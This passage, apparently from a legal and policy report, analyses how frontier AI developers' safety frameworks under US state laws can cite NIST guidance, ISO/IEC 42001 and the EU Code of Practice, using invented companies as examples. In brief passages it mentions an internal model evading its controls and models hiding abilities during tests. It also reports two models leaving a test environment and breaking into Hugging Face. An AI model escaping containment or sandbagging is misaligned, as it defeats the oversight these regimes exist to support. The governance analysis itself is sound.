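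The AI RMF applies only in general terms. The Generative AI Profile names the risk and suggests having a test plan. AI 800-1 has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but it is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November, so a developer writing its framework for New York's 1 January 2027 deadline will not have a final version. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a new test meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk, but the test covers chemistry.

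Suppose a developer gives 60 biology graduates the same written task, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Six of the 30 in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with 12 of the 30 in the second, so the model has raised the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent.

Whether that result is alarming depends on the developer's threshold. The model has reached a threshold set at a doubling of the success rate, but not one set at a rise of 25 percentage points. No final NIST document sets either figure. Because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 3 to plus 43 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no uplift to a large one.

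The test design is just as open. The developer could have recruited novices or experienced virologists, given them an afternoon or a month, and tested the model with its safeguards on or off. It could also have asked for laboratory work instead of a written plan. Each choice could change the result. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is about the methodological problems of such studies. Methods for automated tests are similarly unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

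Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not settle how much risk is acceptable. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. To calculate that risk from the trial's results, the developer would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how many of them fail now for lack of knowledge, and how many would get past the model's safeguards. It would then need a limit to compare the risk with. Measure 2.6 requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, but under Map 1.5 the organisation sets that tolerance itself. One company could accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand that its model contributes to a deadly attack, another could accept only one in a million, and both could meet the two subcategories.

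The state laws do not fill this gap, because they define the harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries but let the developer decide what probability of it is acceptable. Readers therefore learn little from a framework that cites NIST on biological risk until the developer adds its own threshold, test method and limit.

### An unfinished draft and a testing agreement

AI 800-1 is the harder of two borderline cases. In its favour, a federal standards agency published it and outside experts commented on it. *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives comments from biosecurity specialists. ExecutiveGov also reported that, months after the consultation had closed, NIST planned to base its security overlays partly on the draft.

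But NIST published AI 800-1 as a draft for comment, so it had not settled the text and could still have changed or dropped any part of it. The better view is that AI 800-1 is not a national standard, even on the broad reading that admits the AI RMF. A developer can still draw on the draft and explain which practices it took. That explanation would help readers, and it may count towards the clause's third category if other developers have adopted the same practices. The developer should, however, call the document a draft. A company that claimed to meet "NIST's standard on misuse" would be implying an official approval that its safeguards do not have, which could well be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

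A testing agreement with CAISI is not a standard, because it binds only the parties that sign it and gives other companies no guidance. The center makes voluntary agreements with individual developers to evaluate their models, and its predecessor had already tested a model before release, jointly with its British counterpart. If Cedar, the invented company that promised to conform to a standard, signed such an agreement, government scientists might spend three weeks probing its next model for help with weapons or hacking. Cedar could learn more about its model from that testing than from any document in the table.

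Cedar should describe the testing under the fifth item in the statutory list, which covers third-party assessment. The standards clause would apply only if the agreement committed Cedar to a published method, such as the one in AI 800-2, and Cedar would then be incorporating that method. OpenAI has asked for an agreement with the center to count as compliance with state law, but that proposal does not depend on calling the agreement a standard.

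### Standards from other countries

The clause refers to "national standards" without naming a nation. Standards professionals use the phrase for foreign standards too. The British Standards Institution issues British Standards, and China labels its mandatory national standards "GB", short for the Chinese for "national standard", and its recommended ones "GB/T". The professional definition includes these British and Chinese standards but excludes the AI RMF. That is an odd result for an American statute and another reason to doubt that the legislature had this definition in mind.

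California and New York legislators most likely meant "American" when they wrote "national" next to "international." A developer can still discuss a British or Chinese standard, because the clause doesn't list permitted sources, but under this reading it may also leave such standards out. If "national" covered every country, a complete answer might have to explain the developer's approach to the standards of more than a hundred countries, and nothing in the legislative history suggests that anyone wanted this.

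On the sensible reading, a developer may cite foreign standards but need not survey them. These standards will matter most to companies that already follow them. For example, a Chinese developer that met the computing and revenue thresholds and offered its models in California might have based its procedures on Chinese standards. A framework that mentioned only NIST would then misrepresent where those procedures came from.

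## International standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and related documents

"International standards" is the easiest of the clause's three categories to interpret. ISO and IEC label their main documents "International Standard", and national bodies from around the world vote on the texts. The obvious one for a frontier developer to cite is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.

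### How ISO and IEC make a standard

A new standard starts as a proposal. According to ISO, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on it. The proposal goes ahead if a simple majority of the participating members approve and at least five of them nominate experts to work on it. The experts write a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote on a nearly complete text and usually again on a final one.

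To pass either of these later votes, a text needs support from two-thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. If 21 vote in favour and nine against, the text meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because 30 per cent of the votes are negative. Drafters therefore have reason to choose wording that few countries will object to, which may be why so many ISO requirements are general.

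ISO's default schedule allows three years from proposal to publication, and the accelerated one allows two. If members approved a proposal for a standard on catastrophic AI risk in January 2027, the default schedule would run until January 2030, two years after the Illinois framework duty begins. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that ISO reviews its standards every five years. But frontier developers release new models every few months.

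### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI. It is a management-system standard, so it governs how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, assesses risk and reviews itself, and it contains no test that a model must pass. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted the text without changes and told its members to make it a national standard by September. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore both an international standard and, in countries such as Slovenia, a national one.

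The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Suppose Cedar, the invented company that promises to conform to standards, worries that its next model could help criminals break into hospital networks.

Clause 4, on context, requires Cedar to determine its role (it may develop, sell and use AI) and set the boundaries of its management system. The system may cover the whole company or a single product, provided Cedar documents the choice. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, supply the resources and make someone responsible for reporting on the management system's performance. If the system covers only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division, so Cedar's chief executive need not be involved.

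Clause 6, on planning, is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Under it, Cedar sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses how an attack on a hospital would affect the company, individuals and society, estimates a realistic likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. It then chooses treatments, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking, and designated managers must approve the remaining risk. A separate impact assessment must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

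The risk assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. This is difficult for frontier AI because the results of small uplift studies are so uncertain. But Cedar writes the criteria itself, as it would under the NIST AI RMF, and chooses what counts as a risk. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, but allows an organisation to adopt a narrower definition based on the probability and severity of harm. That definition is much closer to the state laws, so a developer citing ISO/IEC 42001 should explain which one it uses.

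The remaining clauses cover how Cedar puts the plan into regular practice. Clause 7, on support, covers needs such as competent staff and proper records. Under clause 8, on operation, Cedar carries out the assessments and treatments it has planned. Clause 9, on evaluation, calls for monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. If an internal audit finds that engineers released an update without testing its hacking ability, clause 10, on improvement, requires Cedar to address both the lapse and its cause. Cedar might change its release software so that nobody can skip the test.

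### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the controls to a Singaporean testing framework, gives their titles, including reporting of concerns (A.3.3), assessing societal impacts (A.5.5), verification and validation (A.6.2.4), event logs (A.6.2.8) and communication of incidents (A.8.4). None of the titles mentions weapons, cyberattacks, model weights or loss of control.

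A company decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks them against the 38 in the annex in case it has missed any. It does not have to apply all 38, and it can add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or excludes. Cedar might exclude the control on customers (A.10.4) for a model that only its own staff use, and add a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights.

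Two companies that conform to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore have quite different safeguards. Each company's statement of applicability is the best place to find out which ones it has, but companies can keep this statement private because the standard requires them to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

### What a certification audit examines

Accredited certifiers follow general rules for auditing management systems, in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since July 2025 there have also been specific rules for AI, in ISO/IEC 42006, or ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). An audit of Cedar would go roughly as follows:

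1. Cedar proposes a scope. The certifier works out how long the audit will take and what expertise the team needs.
2. The certifier asks whether Cedar will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the team cannot audit the system adequately without it, the audit waits until Cedar grants access.
3. In the first stage, the auditors read Cedar's policy, risk criteria and statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit.
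4. In the second stage, they look for evidence that Cedar does what its documents describe. They might pick a recent release and ask for the risk assessment, the manager's approval of the remaining risk and the training records of the staff involved.
5. Cedar corrects any failures, and the certifier decides whether to issue a certificate.
6. The auditors return for surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, a cycle that IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, sets out in its training material.

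Each auditor needs 24 hours of audit training and at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection. Auditors also need at least one year of AI-related experience, which may fall within those four years. The audit team must understand AI risk management and the client's business, but no rule specifically requires expertise in biological weapons or hacking. The certifier may not advise the client on managing AI or carry out the client's internal audits.

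### Why a certificate does not show that a model is safe

Suppose Cedar's testers find that its new model can break into a simulated hospital network. Cedar's criteria allow release if filters block at least 95 per cent of requests for help with such attacks. The filters block 96 per cent, a manager accepts the remaining risk, and Cedar releases the model. An auditor could confirm that the test, comparison and approval took place. Yet if each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, a criminal who rephrased the request 30 times would have about a 71 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The auditor might well question this weak criterion, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify what percentage the filters should block.

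Cedar might also release several models between yearly audits. Even a diligent auditor would have checked only the process Cedar was supposed to apply to those models, and research on other industries has found certified companies that did not follow their own procedures.

ISO does not present the certificate as a judgement on products. Its rules for certifiers require the certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". A company that wants a mark on a product needs a separate product-certification scheme, which may use the certificate as one input.

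A certificate is still better evidence than a company's own word. It shows that an outside auditor checked for named people with real duties, a working process for assessing risk, and a way of correcting failures. A developer could reasonably cite it under internal governance, the ninth item in the statutory list. It is very weak evidence about thresholds or mitigations unless accompanied by the criteria and controls behind it.

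### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had become one of the first frontier developers to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certification. ISO published its specific rules for AI auditors six months later, so Schellman's original audit predates them.

The announcement identifies the system Schellman certified only as "our AI management system" and names no products, teams or models. An Anthropic help page comes closest to a public statement of scope. It lists the certificate among the credentials for "our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API" and directs readers elsewhere for consumer products. This suggests, but does not prove, that the certificate covers only commercial products. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing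 for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, gives no scope. The wording of the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center, determines the scope.

Other companies have been more specific. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, names the four services its certificate covers and reported in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. A narrow scope would also be normal. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) explains that companies generally build their certifications around customer-facing systems because customers are usually the ones asking for certification, although they may choose a broader scope.

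By July 2026, Anthropic was describing its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The same web page describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, so a reader could easily conclude that an auditor had validated that framework. The original audit cannot have covered it, because Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, eleven months after announcing the certificate. A later surveillance audit could have covered it, but only if the framework fell within the certificate's scope.

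### A commercial certificate and an internal model

Suppose Cedar's certificate covers its programming interface and its workplace assistant. Cedar then trains a much more capable model and, instead of selling it, has its own researchers use it to write code and run experiments. Under the tenth item in the statutory list, which covers the risks of internal use, Cedar writes, "We manage these risks under our ISO/IEC 42001-certified AI management system."

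Cedar has some good arguments that its internal models are covered. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it, so nothing in the standard excludes internal models. The same staff may also follow the same procedures for internal and commercial models. If the scope includes developing the models behind the commercial products, it might also include an early version of a future product.

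But the certificate covers only what is inside the scope, and the standard then uses "organization" to mean only that part of the company. The auditors had no reason to ask who could use the research model, what it could reach on Cedar's network, or whether anyone would notice if it evaded its controls. Cedar may also have chosen its controls with customers in mind, and a filter on customers' requests does not restrict an internal agent with access to the company's servers.

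On balance, Cedar's sentence is misleading even if every word is true. Whether it is *materially* misleading depends on what else Cedar discloses. The case that it is would be strong if the certificate is the main evidence Cedar offers on internal use.

Cedar could avoid the problem by stating that the certificate covers two commercial products, that Cedar applies the same procedures to its internal models, and that no outside auditor has checked whether it does. The second statement would commit Cedar to following those procedures internally, which is more useful to the public than the certificate. Cedar could also ask its certifier to extend the certificate to its internal models.

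### Standards for risk management and information security

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for managing risk but leaves most of the method to other documents. ISO 31000 is general guidance on risk management for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. Both contain guidance instead of requirements, so accredited certifiers do not certify developers against either. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, does contain requirements, and companies commonly hold certificates for it. Anthropic lists one next to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

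| Document | Subject | Framework items it could support |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI across an organisation | Internal governance, updates to the framework, incident response |
| ISO 31000 | Managing risk of any kind | Thresholds, mitigations, review before deployment |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing risk from AI | Thresholds, mitigations, review before deployment, risks of internal use |
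| ISO/IEC 27001 | Managing information security | Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights |

A developer could follow the steps of ISO/IEC 23894, which NIST has matched to its own framework. It would define its risk criteria, identify risks, estimate their consequences and likelihoods, and compare the results with the criteria. The criteria correspond to the thresholds in a frontier AI framework, and the comparison to the review before deployment. The developer should also collect public information on comparable systems, so it ought to review its own estimates after a serious incident at a competitor.

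ISO/IEC 27001 deals with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For model weights, confidentiality means that nobody steals them, and integrity means that nobody secretly alters them. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has the same limits as one under ISO/IEC 42001. If its scope is a company's customer database and office network, it does not show that the computing cluster holding an unreleased model's weights is secure.

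### The Oxford comparison

Ziosi, Gealy and their colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. They largely left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one part. They found that the companies' frameworks included much that the standards lacked, and that the standards covered basic matters that the frameworks left vague.

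The frameworks name particular catastrophic risks, whereas the standards describe a process for finding risks of any kind. Some frameworks also use quick early tests to decide when a model needs a fuller evaluation. The general standards rarely mention this practice, outside testing of models, or mitigations such as misuse filters and staged release. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, although ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating them.

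The companies were weakest on the link between capability and risk. In the standards, as in NIST's guidance, the level of risk depends on severity and likelihood. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly describe dangerous capabilities in words, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they seldom explained why they set each threshold where they did or how likely harm would be once a model crossed it. It is therefore unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk for biology as for hacking, even within one company. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the American biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials.

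The companies also did not explain clearly how they estimated risk from the results of model evaluations, which they relied on heavily, or how they combined the results of several methods. The standards also call for checking whether existing safeguards work, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 requires evaluating risk both before and after mitigation, but only some of the companies described doing either.

These findings cover only what companies published, and the memo acknowledges that companies may do more internally. The frameworks also predate the state duties, and Anthropic has since revised its own. AI developers cannot fairly be expected to match aviation's precision, because frontier AI has almost none of the accident records that aviation has collected over decades. A made-up probability could be worse than an honest description in words. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers justify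 their thresholds, explain why they chose a qualitative or quantitative approach, and connect each threshold to severity and likelihood.

The comparison suggests that readers can test a citation of ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 by checking whether the framework defines risk, gives a reason for each threshold, and explains how test results become a judgement about likelihood and harm. If it does none of these, the standard probably had little effect on it. The risks of internal use are a good place to start, because risk assessment under these standards starts from the context in which an organisation uses a system, and a developer knows far more about that context within its own company than among millions of customers.

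### Checking a citation to a document that costs money

NIST publishes its AI documents free of charge, but ISO sells most of its standards. ISO's sales page lists the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), at 225 Swiss francs. The *AI and information security management package*, which combines it with ISO/IEC 27001, costs 342 francs.

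A free sample of ISO/IEC 42001 includes the clauses on context and leadership and most of the clause on planning, and public crosswalks give the titles of the controls. Readers can use these to confirm that the standard requires risk criteria, but not to find out what the control on communicating incidents involves. Developers cannot easily publish the missing text, because ISO's copyright notice forbids them to reproduce any part of the standard without written permission, but they can give clause numbers and describe the requirements in their own words.

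An attorney general or a well-funded campaign group can afford ISO/IEC 42001, but no outsider can buy the documents that show which of the standard's 38 controls a developer applies, what the developer's risk criteria are, or what the auditors found. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone check that a certificate is valid, but this proves little if the certificate's scope is unknown.

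A developer could solve most of this by publishing the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability alongside its framework, and by paraphrasing each requirement next to the protocol that meets it. New York's requirement for detail is another reason to do so. Some entries in the statement might help an attacker, but the developer could redact them under the rules that already protect security information in the framework.

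## The EU Code of Practice as a reference for American frameworks

An American developer that offers its most advanced models in Europe must also follow EU safety rules. The European Commission published a guide to meeting them, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025. The Code covers catastrophic risks in far more detail than the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, so developers have good reason to cite it under the standards clause. However, it does not clearly fall into any of the clause's three categories.

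### What the Code is in law

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The law behind it, the EU AI Act, is binding and places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can show compliance with these duties by adhering to the Code. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, a company that declines to sign must show compliance through "alternative adequate means".

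The EU Code of Practice states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the EU AI Act. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial site by one of the drafters, reproduces the full text. Signing the Code does not satisfy American state law either, although some proposals would change that.

The Code is also a stopgap, because the Act lets developers rely on a code only until a "harmonised standard" appears. European standards bodies such as CEN write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat the company as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Act gives signatories of the Code no such presumption. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 did not by itself create a harmonised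 standard, because the Commission must first request one.

### Which head of the clause it falls under

The Code resembles an international standard in some ways. It was written for use in 27 countries, and companies from Europe and North America have signed it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes ten months of work, four drafts and more than ten workshops with model providers, and calls the result a "kind of standard, even though technically it's not a standard".

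Technically, the Code is neither an international standard nor a national one. The EU is not an international standards body, and no national bodies voted on the text. The Code also treats international standards as separate from itself, since one recital lets signatories rely on them "to the extent they cover the provisions of this Chapter". It is not a national standard because the EU is not a nation.

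The case for calling the Code industry-consensus best practice is stronger. Most of the leading American developers have signed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in American and international rules, starting with a safety framework, and describes them as an emerging global baseline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called the Code's safety chapter "a minimum standard of practice". But a company may sign to reduce its legal risk without believing that every measure is the best available. A measure that companies adopted before a regulator wanted it has a stronger claim to be consensus practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is more useful here because it compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already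 committed to voluntarily.

The Code, however, defines best practice as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time, which is close to the natural meaning of California's phrase. Signatories promise a framework that goes beyond this, and developers cannot yet agree on a measure that goes beyond what they accept.

The Code as a whole is therefore probably not a national standard, an international standard, or a best practice, although some of its measures are best practices because developers generally accept them. A framework that cites only the Code does not describe the developer's approach to national or international standards, and should also discuss NIST and ISO.

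METR takes a more generous view of the Code, listing it under "State, national, and international standards" in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer. The word "State" does not appear in the statutory clause, and METR may have added it to cover documents like the Code.

### The ten commitments

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns catastrophic risk, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose Cedar, the invented company whose next model might help criminals break into hospital networks, signs it.

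Under the first commitment, Cedar writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out when Cedar will run quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards each level of risk requires. The framework also estimates when Cedar's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached. Within five business days of approving the framework, Cedar gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

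The second commitment, on risk identification, requires Cedar to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Cedar must also look for other risks and write scenarios for each one it finds. One scenario might be a criminal group using the model to shut down every hospital in a city.

Under the third commitment, risk analysis, Cedar estimates how likely and how severe the harm in the scenario would be. To do this, it studies past attacks on hospitals, tests the model, and works out the steps by which the model's abilities could lead to harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "unlikely". Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or Cedar has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests that most evaluations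 need at least 20 business days.

Under the fourth commitment, Cedar decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. In METR's sample, a model reaches one cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert 40 hours. Cedar must justify its tiers and add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that underestimated the model. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Cedar chooses the criteria itself, as it does with the NIST and ISO documents, but under the Code it must defend them to a regulator.

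The fifth and sixth commitments cover safety and security mitigations. Safeguards must hold up against people trying to defeat them, so a filter that a criminal could probably get past in 30 attempts would be hard to justify. Cedar must also protect its model's weights against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists specific measures, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every copy. Cedar can replace any of these with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

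Under the seventh commitment, Cedar sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Cedar normally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months.

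The eighth commitment is about who is responsible for what. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient: a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research and products manage the risks, another executive monitors them, and an audit function checks the whole system. Under that arrangement, Cedar's head of research could not also be its chief risk officer.

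The ninth commitment sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The tenth requires Cedar to keep technical documentation for ten years. If the AI Office asks, Cedar must also justify its choice of a particular best practice or a more advanced method.

### What "state-of-the-art" means

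The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so what qualifies changes over time. Suppose two developers find a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests. Their method is state of the art at first, and becomes best practice once other developers accept it. By then, researchers may have found a better one. Even if Cedar follows its framework exactly, a framework that was state of the art when Cedar wrote it may no longer be.

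The requirement varies across the chapter. Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Mitigations need only be "appropriate", which the Code defines to include best practice. A recital also allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a risk.

Copying this commitment into a California framework would be risky. METR's sample includes a promise to "meet and exceed any future standards and best practices" relevant to the framework, and a footnote traces it to the Code's first commitment. If a developer published this promise in California and ISO then issued a relevant standard, the developer could be in breach before it had reviewed the standard. METR warns that its sample may not comply with either regime and does not represent its recommendations. A developer writing one document for both regimes, as OpenAI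 has done, would do better to describe how it will review new standards and decide which to adopt.

### Matching California's items to the Code

METR revised its sample in November 2025 to cover California's law as well as the Code. The revised text is colour-coded by source, and its footnotes quote the first eight of California's ten items beside the passages that address them. The sample covers the subjects of the ninth and tenth items but does not quote them. The crosswalk below draws on METR's pairings for items 2 to 8 and adds the closest measures for items 1, 9 and 10.

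| California item | Closest measures in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practices | 7.3, 10.1 | The Code requires explanations to the AI Office, not a public description |
| 2. Capability thresholds | 1.1, 4.1 | The Code requires measurable tiers and a justification for them |
| 3. Mitigations | 5.1 | The Code requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attack |
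| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | 4.1, 4.2 | The Code forbids going ahead if the risk is unacceptable |
| 5. Third-party assessment | 3.5, Appendix 3.5 | The Code normally requires outside evaluators |
| 6. Updates to the framework | 1.3 | California requires a public justification for material changes |
| 7. Cybersecurity for unreleased weights | 6.1, 6.2, Appendix 4 | The Code specifies a minimum attacker and lists measures |
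| 8. Critical safety incidents | 9.1 to 9.4 | The triggers and deadlines differ |
| 9. Internal governance | 8.1 to 8.3 | The Code specifies which responsibilities to assign |
| 10. Risks of internal use | 1.2, 4.2, 7.1 | The European duty depends on a link to a model on the EU market |

The first row is the weakest match, because no measure in the Code requires a framework to describe how the developer uses outside standards. Measure 7.3 comes closest, but it only requires the model report, which goes to the AI Office, to explain how far the security mitigations align with international standards or other guidance. METR put its sample passage on standards in the section on gathering background information for risk analysis. A developer that starts from its European framework will have to write this part from scratch.

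The tenth row does not show a gap in how the European duties cover internal models. METR points out that these duties cover an internal model if it comes from the same large training run as a model on the EU market. If Cedar trained a model from scratch and used it only for its own research, with no related model on sale in Europe, the European duties might not apply, but California's would if the model met the computing threshold.

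### Where each regime requires more

The biggest difference is what a developer must do about unacceptable risk. In California, Cedar must describe its thresholds and how it reviews its assessments before deployment. It could satisfy the law's wording without explaining why its thresholds make the risk acceptable or promising to hold back a model that exceeded them. The Code requires signatories to do both. They must also look for outside evaluators, whereas a developer could probably state in its California framework that it uses none and explain why.

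California requires developers to publish their whole framework, apart from limited redactions. Signatories of the Code publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so the public may see very little even though the AI Office sees nearly everything. A developer that published only its European summary would therefore fail California's duty to publish, even if its full framework covered all ten items.

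The rules on reporting incidents also differ. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Cedar's unreleased model, and nobody is hurt. Under the Code, Cedar has five days to report a serious breach like this. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that in California unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in injury, so Cedar would probably not have to report the theft there. But if an incident posed an imminent risk of death, California would give Cedar only 24 hours to tell the authorities, which is shorter than any deadline in the Code. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

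The Code and California's law both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as METR shows in a side-by-side list. Only the Code names harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population, while only California's law names murder, assault, extortion or theft committed by a model on its own. The Code's risk identification also covers threats to fundamental rights, which California's definition leaves out unless they cause harm on the statutory scale.

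A copied threshold can also be too high for California law. METR's sample tier for chemical and biological weapons starts at attacks that could cause more than 100 deaths, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50. If Cedar copied METR's tier, a model that could help someone kill 70 people would fall below Cedar's threshold but still pose a catastrophic risk under state law.

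### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways. For an American framework, xAI is in the same position as a full signatory. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

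The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the AI Office's powers to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The Office has also opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on the models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

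The AI Office enforces the Act, not the Code, so these powers apply equally to Meta and Anthropic. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office is limited more by its capacity than by its powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Code's chairs had supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100.

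An episode in July shows how much a regulator still depends on what companies tell it. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A company could meet every deadline in the Code and still cause this by publishing its account before its report was due.

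### A non-signatory that cites the Code

Suppose Dogwood, another invented developer, refuses to sign the Code because it objects to the copyright chapter, but its California framework includes the sentence, "We follow the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice."

Dogwood is free to do this, since anyone can adopt measures from a public document. Outsiders already compare non-signatories with the Code. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures on release decisions and internal responsibility with the frameworks of several companies, including Meta.

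Dogwood's sentence would, however, bind it more tightly in California than in Europe. If Dogwood released a model without looking for outside evaluators, the AI Office might accept its internal testing as an adequate alternative. California's attorney general could seek a penalty for the same omission, because Dogwood had published a promise to follow a chapter that requires developers to look for outside evaluators. A signatory that put the same sentence in its California framework would face the same penalty, but it would also have made the commitment in Europe.

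The sentence could also be false or misleading. Many readers would assume that Dogwood had signed the Code and was sending the AI Office the reports that signatories promise. If it was not sending them, it would not be following the chapter. And if Dogwood told the AI Office that its own method for deciding which risks were acceptable departed from the Code's, it could not credibly tell Californians that it followed the whole chapter.

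Dogwood should instead write that it has not signed the Code, list the measures it has adopted, and say where each appears in its framework. It should also give the Code's date, because the chairs have recommended regular revisions, perhaps every two years.

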